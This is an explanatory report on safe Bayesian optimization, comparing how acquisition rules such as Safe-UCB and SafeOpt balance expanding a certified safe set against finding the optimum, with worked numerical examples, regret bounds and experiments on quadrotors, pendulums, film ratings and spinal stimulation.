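# How safe Bayesian optimization chooses the next point: expanding the safe set versus finding the optimum

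## What has to be decided when every trial must be safe?

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for tuning a system when some settings are dangerous and nobody knows in advance exactly which ones. Ordinary Bayesian optimization fits a probability model to the results of past trials and uses it to choose the next setting to try. It suits problems where trials are slow or expensive, or cause wear on a machine, so a few dozen have to be enough. The safe version also requires every setting tried, not only the one finally recommended, to respect a safety limit. Engineers have used it on quadrotors, industrial drives and legged robots, and medical researchers have used it to tune electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where a bad setting can cause pain.

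Many tuning problems have limits but are not safety problems in this sense. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review covering 110 hardware studies, distinguishes constrained optimization, which may break a limit during the search as long as the final answer respects it, from safe optimization, which must never break it. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) expresses the difference as a budget of failures, which is zero in the strict case.

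### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned two controller gains on a small commercial quadrotor that had to move one metre and settle. One gain set how strongly the drone reacted to a position error, and the other damped its speed. The on-board controller was proprietary and the researchers had no model of it, so they could only learn how a pair of gains behaved by flying the drone with them. They started from a pair that flew badly but stably, and they let the search range include gains that would certainly cause a crash. After 30 flights, the method had found a fast, smooth response without trying an unsafe pair.

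In that experiment, "unsafe" meant performing much worse than the starting pair. The same definition failed on a second, more sophisticated controller, which was scored on how closely the drone tracked its target. Aggressive settings scored well but amplified sensor noise, and the drone crashed. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a separate limit on angular velocity, 0.5 radians per second, and the search avoided the dangerous settings.

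The general problem therefore has two unknown functions. The objective f(x) measures how well setting x performs. The safety function g(x) must stay at or above a known threshold, which can always be made 0 by shifting g; for the quadrotor, g was 0.5 minus the highest angular velocity during the flight. The task is to

maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≥ 0, using only trials x₁, x₂, … that themselves satisfy g(xₜ) ≥ 0.

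Each trial normally returns a noisy measurement of both functions. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the problem with a single function as both the objective and the safety function. Later work usually separates the two and often has several safety functions. For example, in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues tuned two controller gains for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorized arm must balance upright. They used one safety function for the angle of the arm and another for the angle of the rod. They started from one safe setting and ran 20 trials, none of which was unsafe.

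### Gaussian processes and confidence intervals

Avoiding unsafe trials means judging settings that nobody has tried. The usual tool is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions. For every setting x it gives a mean μ(x), which is the current estimate of the function there, and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The user supplies a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how strongly the values at two settings go together. Typically the link weakens with distance. If the model starts from a mean of 0 everywhere, then after a batch of trials with results y

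μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each tried setting, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

To illustrate the formulas with made-up numbers, suppose the starting standard deviation is 1, there is no noise, and the first trial gives a safety value of 1. At a nearby setting whose safety value has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one, the mean becomes 0.9 and the standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. At a more distant setting with a correlation of 0.8, the mean becomes 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.6. A measurement is therefore more informative about nearby settings than about distant ones.

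The confidence interval at x runs from the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) to the upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x), so its width is 2βσ(x). A larger β makes the search more cautious. (Some papers, including the two from 2015 and 2016 above, write √β instead of β.) With β = 2, the lower bound on safety is 0.03 at the nearer neighbour, just above the threshold, and −0.4 at the farther one. With β = 3, the lower bound at the nearer neighbour drops to −0.41, so it fails too.

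How large must β be? Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the requirement: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function has to lie inside its interval at every setting and at every step of the search simultaneously. An interval that is right 95% of the time at any one point is not enough, because a single error in the wrong place can let a dangerous setting through. One choice that meets the requirement, under assumptions about the function and the noise, appears in Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*:

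βₜ = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which is roughly a measure of its size and irregularity under the kernel. R describes the size of the noise, and γₜ₋₁ is the most information that t − 1 measurements could provide about the function. So β grows as the trials accumulate, and also if the user chooses a smaller failure probability δ.

Most practical applications fix β at a constant such as 2 or 3 instead of computing it, according to Stenger and colleagues, and the quadrotor flights used 2. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, object that the safety guarantee no longer holds with a fixed value. They also find the formula hard to use, because engineers have no established way to derive B from what they know about a machine. The 2024 paper tested a fixed β of 2 by running SafeOpt,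 the complete search algorithm introduced with the original problem in 2015, 10,000 times on one artificial function. The search broke the safety limit in 2,862 of the runs. The failure rate on real robots may differ, since their functions may be easier or harder, but 30 safe flights with one drone are weak evidence that a fixed β is safe.

The noise matters too. Most safe methods assume that its spread is the same everywhere and that extreme values are rare. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) point out in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* that many real systems do not behave this way.

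### The safe seed and the safe set

Before the first measurement, a GP with a mean of 0 everywhere provides no basis for considering any setting safe. The search therefore needs a safe seed, S₀, which consists of one or more settings the user already knows are safe. A simulation or an engineer's experience can often supply the seed. It can perform poorly, as the quadrotor's first pair of gains did.

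From the seed grows the safe set, which holds every setting that the model currently certifies as safe with high probability. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, add a setting when its own lower bound on g reaches the threshold, as in the calculation above. The original method of Sui and colleagues uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast g can change with distance. If a certified setting x′ has lower bound l(x′), then g cannot have fallen below l(x′) − L·d(x, x′) at a distance of d(x, x′). The method certifies x as soon as some x′ in the safe set satisfies

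l(x′) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

In both versions a setting that has entered the safe set stays there.

In each round, the method updates the GPs with the latest measurements and recomputes the safe set, which contains the settings certified as safe to try. An acquisition rule then scores the settings in this set and picks the one with the highest score. The engineer runs a trial at that setting.

### A seven-point example

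This example uses illustrative numbers. Seven settings, numbered 0 to 6, lie on a line one unit apart. The safety threshold is 0 and L is 1. Settings 1 to 4 are the safe seed, and the search has not yet certified any others.

| Point | In the safe set? | Safety interval (g) | Objective interval (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | – | [−0.5, 0.8] |
| 1 | yes | [0.1, 1.3] | [0.0, 0.5] |
| 2 | yes | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.9, 1.6] |
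| 3 | yes | [0.9, 1.3] | [1.2, 1.8] |
| 4 | yes | [0.2, 1.2] | [0.7, 1.1] |
| 5 | no | – | [0.5, 2.4] |
| 6 | no | – | [0.0, 2.3] |

The Lipschitz test uses safety intervals only at certified points, so the table has none for 0, 5 and 6. The objective's GP, however, gives an interval everywhere, including at points the search is not yet allowed to try.

Point 5 has the highest upper bound on the objective, 2.4, so an ordinary optimizer that picks the largest upper bound would try it next. But point 5 fails the safety test. Based on point 4, which is one unit away, its guaranteed safety value is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Point 3 has a better lower bound but is two units away, which gives 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and points 1 and 2 give even lower values. Point 0 also fails, because its highest guaranteed value, which comes from point 1, is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.

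Points 0 and 5 may be safe, but the measurements so far don't rule out g dropping below 0 there. Point 5 would pass if the lower bound at point 4 rose from 0.2 to at least 1, and point 0 would pass if the same happened at point 1. Both are possible, since the upper bounds at points 4 and 1 are 1.2 and 1.3. Point 6 would need a lower bound of 2 at point 4, which the interval there rules out, so it cannot pass until point 5 has been measured.

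### How far the safe set can grow

That step-by-step growth is what the one-step reachability operator of Sui and colleagues formalizes. Noise prevents anyone from learning g exactly, so suppose that trials have pinned it down to within a tolerance ε at every point of a set S. The Lipschitz test then extends S to

R(S) = S ∪ {x : g(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x′ in S}.

With several safety functions, a new point has to pass the test for each of them. Applying R to the seed gives the points that one round of expansion could certify, applying it again gives those that a second round could add, and so on. Among finitely many points the growth must stop. The set at which it stops, R̄(S₀), is the reachable safe set, and the target of the search is the best objective value inside it:

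f⋆ = max f(x) over all x in R̄(S₀).

Suppose that in the example the true safety values are 0.7 at point 1, 1.1 at point 4, 0.6 at point 5 and 0.3 at point 6. With ε = 0, point 4 certifies point 5, because 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 is positive. Point 5 does not certify point 6, because 0.6 − 1 is negative, and point 1 does not certify point 0, because 0.7 − 1 is also negative. The reachable safe set is therefore {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Point 6 is safe but can't be reached, even if it has the highest objective value of the seven points. If ε is 0.2 instead, point 4 no longer certifies point 5, because 1.1 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.1, and the search can never leave its seed.

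The operator uses the true g, so nobody can compute the reachable set during the search. Proofs use it as the benchmark because no method that learns g only to within ε and extrapolates by the Lipschitz test alone can certify a point outside it, so requiring the global optimum would be unfair. The reachable set depends on the seed. The search never reaches a second safe region that lies behind a stretch of unsafe settings, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that a poor seed together with very cautious exploration can confine the search to a small area around its starting point.

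### Expand, optimize or both

Every trial must come from the safe set, but it can be chosen to optimize the objective or to expand the set. In the example, a trial at point 3 helps optimize because it narrows the estimate at the setting that currently has the best lower bound on the objective. A trial at point 4 cannot find a better setting, since the objective is at most 1.1 there and at least 1.2 at point 3. It might, however, expand the safe set by showing that point 5 is safe, and the objective there could be as high as 2.4. Some trials do both, for instance when a promising setting lies at the edge of the safe set. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes the choice as picking a point that optimizes the objective "and/or" expands the safe set, and Stenger and colleagues count the trade-off as part of the field's main challenge.

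Whether an expanding trial was worth its cost depends on how one keeps score. Simple regret is the gap between the best reachable value and the best value tried so far:

simple regret after T trials = f⋆ − max f(xₜ), over t = 1, …, T.

Cumulative regret adds up the gaps of all trials:

cumulative regret after T trials = Σ (f⋆ − f(xₜ)), over t = 1, …, T.

Cumulative regret normally sums each trial's gap from the best reachable value, though some papers, such as *Bayes-Split-Edge* (2025), a study of wireless systems, measure the gap from the best feasible value instead. Cumulative regret suits cases where every trial matters, such as treatment sessions for a patient, while simple regret suits an engineer who will keep only the final setting.

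Suppose the true objective values are 1.5 at point 3, 0.9 at point 4 and 2.0 at point 5, so that f⋆ = 2.0, and that one precise trial at point 4 is enough to certify point 5. A search that tries point 3 three times ends with a simple regret of 0.5 and a cumulative regret of 1.5. A search that tries points 3, 4 and 5 in turn ends with a simple regret of 0 and a cumulative regret of 0.5 + 1.1 + 0 = 1.6. After three trials, the second search is better on simple regret but slightly worse on cumulative regret. If each search then stays at its last point, the second also becomes better on cumulative regret at the fourth trial, because point 3 adds another 0.5 and point 5 adds nothing.

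If point 5 had been unreachable and point 3 had been the best of the remaining four, the same trial at point 4 would have added 0.6 to the cumulative regret without improving anything. When the acquisition rule has to choose, the intervals in the table are consistent with either outcome.

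## Why can a rule that looks only for the best safe point get stuck?

The simplest acquisition rule takes a standard method of ordinary Bayesian optimization and confines it to the safe set. That method, GP-UCB, tries the point with the highest upper bound on the objective. Sui and colleagues named the confined version Safe-UCB and used it as a baseline for SafeOpt:

xₜ = the point x in the safe set with the largest μ(x) + βσ(x),

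where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the objective.

In the seven-point example, Safe-UCB tries point 3, which has the highest upper bound in the safe set, 1.8. Repeated trials there narrow the interval around the true value of 1.5. If point 3's upper bound falls below point 2's upper bound of 1.6, the rule switches to point 2 for a while. It never tries point 4, whose upper bound is only 1.1, because a correct upper bound at point 3 can't drop below 1.2. Only trials at point 4 can add point 5 to the safe set, so the search stays at a simple regret of 0.5.

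The safe set could still grow by accident. The GP links neighbouring points, so trials at point 3 also narrow the safety interval at point 4. In this example, they probably won't narrow it enough. Point 5 can be certified only if the lower bound at point 4 reaches 1. The upper bound there is 1.2, so the half-width of the interval has to shrink from 0.5 to 0.1 or less. If the errors at points 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.9, even knowing g exactly at point 3 leaves a half-width of 0.5 × √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.22, at point 4.

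### Where the case for optimism breaks down

Without a safety limit, choosing the highest upper bound is a sound strategy, and the proof is short. Let x⋆ be the best point, u the upper bound on the objective and l the lower bound. If the intervals are correct, then f(x⋆) ≤ u(x⋆). The rule picked xₜ because no point has a higher upper bound, so u(x⋆) ≤ u(xₜ). Hence

f(x⋆) − f(xₜ) ≤ u(xₜ) − l(xₜ).

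The regret of a trial is at most the width of the interval at the point tried. A trial can therefore have large regret only where the model is very uncertain, and the trial reduces that uncertainty, so the search can't keep choosing points with large regret.

Safe-UCB compares xₜ only with other points in the safe set. If x⋆ is outside that set, the second inequality can fail, and the regret no longer has to shrink with the width. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) identifies the same difficulty in problems where payoff and safety are both linear functions of the action. There, the estimated safe set starts as a small part of the true one, and the best action may not be in it.

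Safe-UCB gets stuck because it scores points on the objective alone. It uses the safety function to exclude points but ignores what a trial might reveal about safety, which is the only reason to try point 4. A boundary point can be useless as a solution and still be the only way to reach a better region. Replacing the upper bound with another measure of progress on the objective doesn't fix this. Bottero and colleagues describe an entropy-search rule restricted to the safe set getting stuck in the same way.

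### The evidence from experiments

Sui and colleagues tested Safe-UCB against SafeOpt, which also tries points that might expand the safe set. They drew 100 functions from a GP on a 50 by 50 grid over the unit square, and started from 100 random safe seeds on each function. Each run had 100 trials. They scored the algorithms by simple regret, averaged over all runs.

SafeOpt had the lower average regret. The researchers attribute this to Safe-UCB sometimes failing to expand from boundary points whose values were only slightly above the safety threshold, and then getting stuck at a local optimum. They reported average curves and did not count the runs that got stuck, so the gap could come from a few bad failures or many mild ones. The test functions also came from the same kind of GP that the rules used as their model. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of the acquisition rule, but it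 gives little evidence of how often real functions have shapes that cause this problem.

The same paper's two tests on real data showed a much smaller difference. In one, the rules recommended films to users from a database of 1,682 films, and a film counted as safe if the user's rating was at least the average of all ratings. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than Safe-UCB, but all the rules found a top-rated film quickly. Ratings only run from 1 to 5, so a user can give many films the same top rating, and a search that misses one region may still find one of them. The other test used recorded muscle responses to spinal stimulation in injured rats. Safe-UCB and SafeOpt both explored a large part of the reachable set and obtained very similar average responses.

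*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) reports a less favourable result for the simple rule. The researchers used separate random functions for the objective and for safety, with 100 candidate points and 500 trials per run. Their version of Safe-UCB had almost linear cumulative regret with small, medium and large safe seeds, which means that its trials hardly improved on average. They attribute this to a failure to expand the safe set properly.

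### When the objective is also the safety function

Sui and colleagues used one function as both the objective and the safety constraint in their tests, as in the first quadrotor experiment. For problems of this form, one of Fiedler and colleagues' algorithms also chooses the point with the highest upper bound within a certified safe set.

Safe-UCB is less likely to get stuck. A point at the edge of the safe set usually has few measurements nearby, so its confidence interval is wide. Its lower bound can't be far below the safety threshold, or the point would not have been certified as safe, so the wide interval gives it a high upper bound. This uncertainty leads Safe-UCB to sample at the edge, and the safe set may grow as a by-product.

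This stops once measurements show that an edge point is mediocre. Suppose that the threshold is 0, L is 1, and an edge point has the interval [0.1, 0.6]. To certify a neighbour at a distance of 0.2, the edge point's lower bound has to rise to 0.2, which takes more measurements there. Safe-UCB will not take them if another safe point already has a lower bound of 0.7, because that is above the edge point's upper bound. Sui and colleagues saw this failure in their synthetic test. Having a single function for both roles therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee enough expansion.

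The guarantee becomes possible if the objective must stay below a maximum instead of above a minimum. For example, an engineer might want to load a machine as heavily as possible without exceeding a limit. The best safe points are then at the boundary of the safe set, so searching for a high value leads there. Losalka and Scarlett (2023), in *Benefits of monotonicity in safe exploration with Gaussian processes*, analysed this case. They also assumed that raising one variable, the safety variable s, raises f whatever the other settings x are, and that s = 0 is always safe. In this report's notation, the safety function is g = h − f, where h is the maximum allowed value of f, so g falls as s rises.

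Their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the largest certified s for each x. At these boundary points the upper bound on f equals h, unless the whole range of s is already safe. Plain Safe-UCB would see a tie between them and could keep returning to the same one. M-SafeUCB picks the boundary point where f is most uncertain. No safe point can have a value above h, so the regret of that trial is at most

h − f(s, x) ≤ u(s, x) − l(s, x),

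which is again the width of the interval. The optimism argument works even though the best point may still be outside the safe set, because h limits how good that point can be. Losalka and Scarlett proved that the cumulative regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of trials and the average regret per trial goes to 0.

### Monotone safety with a separate objective

Using a single function for both benefit and danger is a strong restriction. In a drug trial, for instance, toxicity usually rises with the dose, but the benefit may peak and then decline. In *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) therefore kept the monotonicity assumption only for safety and let the objective rise or fall with s.

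The new algorithm, M-SafeOpt, needs two more constants. L_f is the maximum rate at which the objective can rise as s increases, and L′ is the minimum rate at which danger rises. Together they cap how high the objective can be at any safe point beyond the boundary. Suppose the highest certified dose is 0.4 and its toxicity could be as much as 0.1 below the limit. If toxicity rises by at least 0.5 per unit of dose, it reaches the limit at a dose of 0.6 or less. If the benefit rises by at most 1 per unit and its upper bound at the boundary is 0.5, no safe dose beyond the boundary can have a benefit above 0.7. If another treatment already guarantees 0.8, there is no reason to expand the safe set for this one.

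The same calculation gives the proof. The possible extra dose is at most the width of the toxicity interval divided by L′, so the possible extra benefit is at most L_f/L′ times that width. Every trial's regret then depends on interval widths, which shrink as measurements accumulate. After T trials the cumulative regret is at most of the order

(1 + L_f/L′) × (β_g√(Tγ_g) + β_f√(Tγ_f)),

where γ is the most information that T measurements could give about each function. For the common squared exponential kernel, this is sublinear.

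Losalka and Scarlett consider a toxicity curve that stays almost flat, a tiny distance e below the limit, before crossing it. Telling whether a dose is just above or just below the limit then takes on the order of 1/e² noisy measurements. If the benefit keeps rising along the flat stretch, the search must locate the crossing to find the best dose.

M-SafeOpt sometimes measures a boundary point to learn about safety, so it is not purely optimistic. Monotonicity helps it tell which boundary points are worth testing. In a simulated trial of two drugs, its average regret per trial fell towards 0, while a version of SafeOpt kept sampling poor doses near the boundary. On a pendulum task, the two methods did about equally well. Each test had only five repetitions, and M-SafeOpt normally received constants computed from the true functions, which a real user would not have. Cautious values, wrong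 by a factor of 2 or 5, kept the guarantee but slowed the search.

### Exploring before being optimistic

Amani and colleagues proposed a different algorithm, SGP-UCB, which needs no monotone variable. It samples random points from the safe seed for T′ trials, then runs Safe-UCB for the rest. The first phase must be long enough that the safe set contains the best point when the second phase begins. The usual optimism argument then applies.

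They define the best point x⋆ as the one with the highest objective among all points where g is at least ε above the threshold. With the threshold at 0, a correct confidence interval gives

l_g(x⋆) ≥ g(x⋆) − 2βσ_g(x⋆) ≥ ε − 2βσ_g(x⋆).

So x⋆ is certified once 2βσ_g(x⋆) is no larger than ε. Surprisingly, trials at the seed alone must bring it that low, even though the seed may be far from x⋆.

That is possible if the seed is rich enough, which is the extra assumption. Take a safety function that is a weighted sum of m known features, as a linear function is. If the seed contains m points whose features are linearly independent, trials there can determine all m weights, and the weights give g everywhere. The theorem measures richness by λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the features over the seed, and requires λ > 0. With noise variance s², a sufficient length for the first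 phase is the larger of

8s²β²/(λε²) and (8/λ) ln(m/δ).

The cumulative regret is then at most B·T′ + β√(C·T·γ), where B limits the loss in one exploratory trial and C depends only on the noise. The first term bounds the regret from exploring, and the second is the usual bound on the regret from choosing points optimistically.

For a linear safety function, the seed needs only about as many points as there are variables. The earlier paper *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) calculates the seed from a known limit on the size of the coefficients. The squared exponential kernel has infinitely many features, so the proof uses a finite approximation, and the number of seed points needed grows steeply with the number of variables. Losalka and Scarlett object that this "one-shot" expansion suits only finite-dimensional or extremely smooth kernels. The objection seems right,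 because a local dip in safety far from the seed would barely affect measurements at the seed.

The phase length that the guarantee requires is also impractical. In the experiments of Amani and colleagues, the noise standard deviation was 0.1, ε was 0.01 and their formula makes β² about 46. For the squared exponential kernel, the 8 in the first expression becomes 16, so even with λ at 1, its highest possible value, the first phase would take about 73,000 trials, but the runs had only 500. They instead ended the phase when the safe set had not grown for 20 trials, or after 100 trials at most.

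With that shortcut, the result depended on how many of the 100 points were in the seed. With 21 to 25, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt, which expands the safe set first and optimizes afterwards. With 11 to 20, StageOpt did comparatively well, and with 10 or fewer, SGP-UCB did poorly. The scoring also favoured SGP-UCB when the seed was large, because regret was measured against the best safe point anywhere, which the other two rules could not always reach.

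Later work on sequential decisions suggests that a separate exploration phase is sometimes unnecessary. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a bonus to the optimistic score to offset the distance between the estimated safe set and the best action. This works from the start if the straight line from a known safe action to any other action contains only available actions, since the search can then advance along it. If the line has gaps, the algorithm first needs a phase of pure exploration. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines separate bonuses for exploration and expansion in a single objective, and proves sublinear cumulative regret for learning control policies. It criticizes a separate learning phase because the effort goes to something unrelated to the task and performance can be arbitrarily poor until the phase ends.

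## How does SafeOpt choose between expanding and optimizing?

SafeOpt avoids Safe-UCB's problem by keeping two lists of safe points, those that might expand the safe set and those that might be the best. In each round, it tries whichever point on the two lists has the widest confidence interval. The user doesn't set a schedule or weight for expansion, so the balance depends on where the model is most uncertain.

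Sui and colleagues defined SafeOpt for a single function that was both the objective and the safety function. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to separate safety functions and called it SafeOpt-MC, for "multiple constraints". The steps below follow the extended version with one safety function. According to Kim and colleagues, later algorithms inspired by SafeOpt generally build the same sets in the same order.

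### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt starts each round by updating its confidence intervals. The GP gives a new interval for every point after each trial, and SafeOpt keeps only the part that overlaps with the old one. If the safety interval at a point was [0.1, 1.3] and the new one is [0.3, 1.4], the algorithm uses [0.3, 1.3]. The bounds can therefore only tighten. The overlap is as reliable as the intervals themselves, because the guarantee already requires all of them to be correct at once, and if they are, the true value lies in the overlap. At the seed points, the safety interval starts as everything from 0 upwards, since the user has declared them safe.

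The algorithm then uses the Lipschitz test to add newly certified points to the safe set S.

Next come the expanders, which form the set G. The test is the same except that it uses the upper bound on safety, u_g, in place of the lower bound:

G = {x in S : u_g(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x′ outside S}.

SafeOpt's test for expanders is optimistic: it checks whether x could certify a new point as safe if the true safety value at x were as high as the interval allows. The algorithm counts the new points x could certify, but it uses only whether the count is above 0. An expander that might add one point therefore has the same status as one that might add a hundred.

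The potential maximizers form the set M, where u_f and l_f are the bounds on the objective:

M = {x in S : u_f(x) ≥ the highest l_f in S}.

A safe point outside M can't be the best, because some other safe point is certain to have a higher objective value.

Finally, SafeOpt scores each point in G or M by its width w(x), which is the larger of the widths of its two intervals:

w(x) = max(u_f(x) − l_f(x), u_g(x) − l_g(x)).

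SafeOpt measures both functions at the point with the highest score, then starts the next round. If the user wants an answer at any stage, it recommends the safe point with the highest lower bound on the objective, which may differ from the point it would try next.

Building the sets takes computing time but requires no trials. For the quadrotor, each round took well under a second on a laptop. The algorithm needs a finite list of candidate points, which becomes very long when there are many settings to tune.

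### The seven-point example

In the seven-point example, point 1 is an expander because its upper bound on safety is 1.3, and 1.3 − 1 = 0.3 would be enough to certify point 0. Point 4 is an expander because 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 would be enough to certify point 5. Points 2 and 3 are not expanders because they are at least two units from any uncertified point, and their upper bounds of 1.2 and 1.3 are too low to certify a point that far away.

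The highest lower bound on the objective is 1.2, at point 3. Points 2 and 3 have upper bounds above this, so they are the potential maximizers.

| Point | List | Safety width | Objective width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | expander | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | potential maximizer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | potential maximizer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | expander | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

SafeOpt tries point 1, which is a poor choice. At best, the trial would show that point 0 is safe, but the objective there is at most 0.8, and point 3 already guarantees 1.2. SafeOpt can't take this into account because its definition of an expander doesn't include the objective.

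Suppose each trial is precise. The trial at point 1 measures a safety value of 0.7, which is too low to certify point 0, so point 1 is no longer an expander. Point 4 now has the highest score, and the trial there measures a safety value of 1.1, which certifies point 5. The objective interval at point 5 is [0.5, 2.4], so it joins the potential maximizers with a score of at least 1.9, and SafeOpt tries it next. That trial measures an objective value of 2.0, which rules out points 2 and 3, and a safety value of 0.6, which is too low to certify point 6, so further trials would add no useful information.

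SafeOpt has found the best reachable point in three trials, whereas Safe-UCB would have stayed at point 3. However, the detour to point 1 added at least 1.5 to the cumulative regret, because the objective there is at most 0.5. The detour could have been much longer if there were a hundred safe but mediocre settings to the left of point 1, since SafeOpt would keep certifying them for as long as their safety intervals were the widest on the lists.

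The quadrotor flights followed a similar pattern. The first three trials were close together near the starting gains to establish a safe region. The next trials were widely spaced and expanded that region, and later ones were close together around the best gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that early trials go almost entirely to expansion because the most uncertain points usually lie at the edge of the safe set.

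### Why the search cannot stall

The proof uses the fact that no point can join the expanders or the potential maximizers while the safe set stays the same. A point can join the expanders only if its upper bound on safety is high enough, and upper bounds never rise. It can join the potential maximizers only if its upper bound on the objective rises above the best lower bound, which never falls.

SafeOpt always picks the candidate point with the widest confidence interval. Its candidate lists can only shrink and no interval ever widens, so the width at the chosen point can't increase from one trial to the next.

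It must also go towards 0, because there is a limit to how much the trials can reveal. A measurement at a point with standard deviation σ provides ½ ln(1 + σ²/s²) nats of information, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. All the measurements together can't provide more than γ. If the GP's starting variance is at most 1, this limits the sum of the squared widths at the chosen points to Cβ²γ, with

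C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/s²).

The latest width is the smallest, so after n trials without any change in the safe set it satisfies

w ≤ β√(Cγ/n).

For common kernels, γ grows slowly enough that this eventually falls below any tolerance ε. The latest trial was at the point with the widest interval on the lists, so by then every interval on them is at most ε wide.

At that stage the safe set must grow if it can. Suppose the reachability operator would add a new point x because of a safe point z, meaning that g(z) − ε − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0. The upper bound at z is at least g(z), so z is an expander. Its interval is then at most ε wide, so its lower bound is at least g(z) − ε, which is high enough to certify x by the Lipschitz test. If no new point appears, SafeOpt has already found the whole reachable safe set.

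The best point in the safe set is always a potential maximizer, because its upper bound is at least its true value and no correct lower bound in the set can exceed that value. Once this point's confidence interval is at most ε wide, its lower bound is within ε of its true value. The recommended point has a lower bound at least as high, so its true value is also within ε of the best.

### The sample bound

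Let N be the number of points in the reachable safe set when ε = 0. The safe set can never become larger than this, and each expansion adds at least one point, so there can't be more than N expansions. Adding up the trials gives the theorem of Sui and colleagues. Let t* be the smallest number that satisfies

t* / (β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε²,

with β and γ taken at trial t*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and from trial t* onwards the recommended point is within ε of the best reachable value f⋆.

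The factor N + 1 allows for the worst case, in which the safe set grows by one point at a time and the search has to narrow its intervals again after each step. The ε² appears because halving an interval takes about four times as many noisy measurements. C increases with the noise, from about 1.7 at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 to about 11.5 at a standard deviation of 1. On the left, a larger β means wider intervals to narrow, and a larger γ means there is more to learn about the function. Both can grow with the number of trials, so the search needs more trials than the right-hand side alone implies.

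The algorithm never uses ε. The user can stop the search once every interval on the two lists is at most ε wide, and the guarantee on the recommended point then holds. The intervals normally become this narrow long before t*.

In the seven-point example, N is 5. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an ε of 0.1 and a fixed β of 2, the theorem's bound on the number of trials, t*, is more than 31,000, even if γ is only as large as the information from repeated trials at a single point. Yet about six trials at point 4 would be enough to certify point 5 if their results averaged the true value. The theorem proves that SafeOpt eventually succeeds, but its bound is too large to help plan a budget of 30 flights.

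The β in the original theorem is also far too large to use. Sui and colleagues set β² = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ), where B is here a limit on the squared norm of the function. At trial 30, with δ = 0.05 and γ as low as 1, the intervals extend more than 280 standard deviations on each side of the mean. The newer formula from the StageOpt paper, quoted above, gives much narrower intervals.

Both formulas require a bound on the function's norm. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, propose a method that doesn't require this bound but allows a chosen fraction of trials to be unsafe.

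The quadrotor software also departed from the theorem by certifying points with the GP's lower bounds alone, without a Lipschitz constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues could still prove this version safe, given a valid β, but they say that full exploration of the reachable set is difficult to prove. Sui and colleagues have a result for a compromise in which a point may pass either this test or the Lipschitz test. The N + 1 in the bound then becomes the total number of candidate points, safe or not, which would be 2,500 on the grid they used for their synthetic functions.

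### Film ratings and spinal stimulation

SafeOpt had lower average regret than Safe-UCB on those synthetic functions. The two tests on real data also included GP-UCB, which ignores safety, and they mainly show how much the safety restriction changes a search.

The film ratings came from MovieLens-100k, which covers 943 users. Sui and colleagues set some users aside for testing. They used the other users' ratings to derive 20 numbers that describe each film and a probability distribution over the 20 matching numbers that describe a user's taste. A user's expected rating of a film is the sum of the film's numbers weighted by the user's numbers, which gives a GP with a linear kernel. Each search ran for 300 trials and could recommend only films that the test user had rated.

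For one user, the safe seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which they had rated 5. GP-UCB recommended *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and then *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt began with *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above the threshold. Safe-UCB's first four choices were also safe, and two of them matched SafeOpt's.

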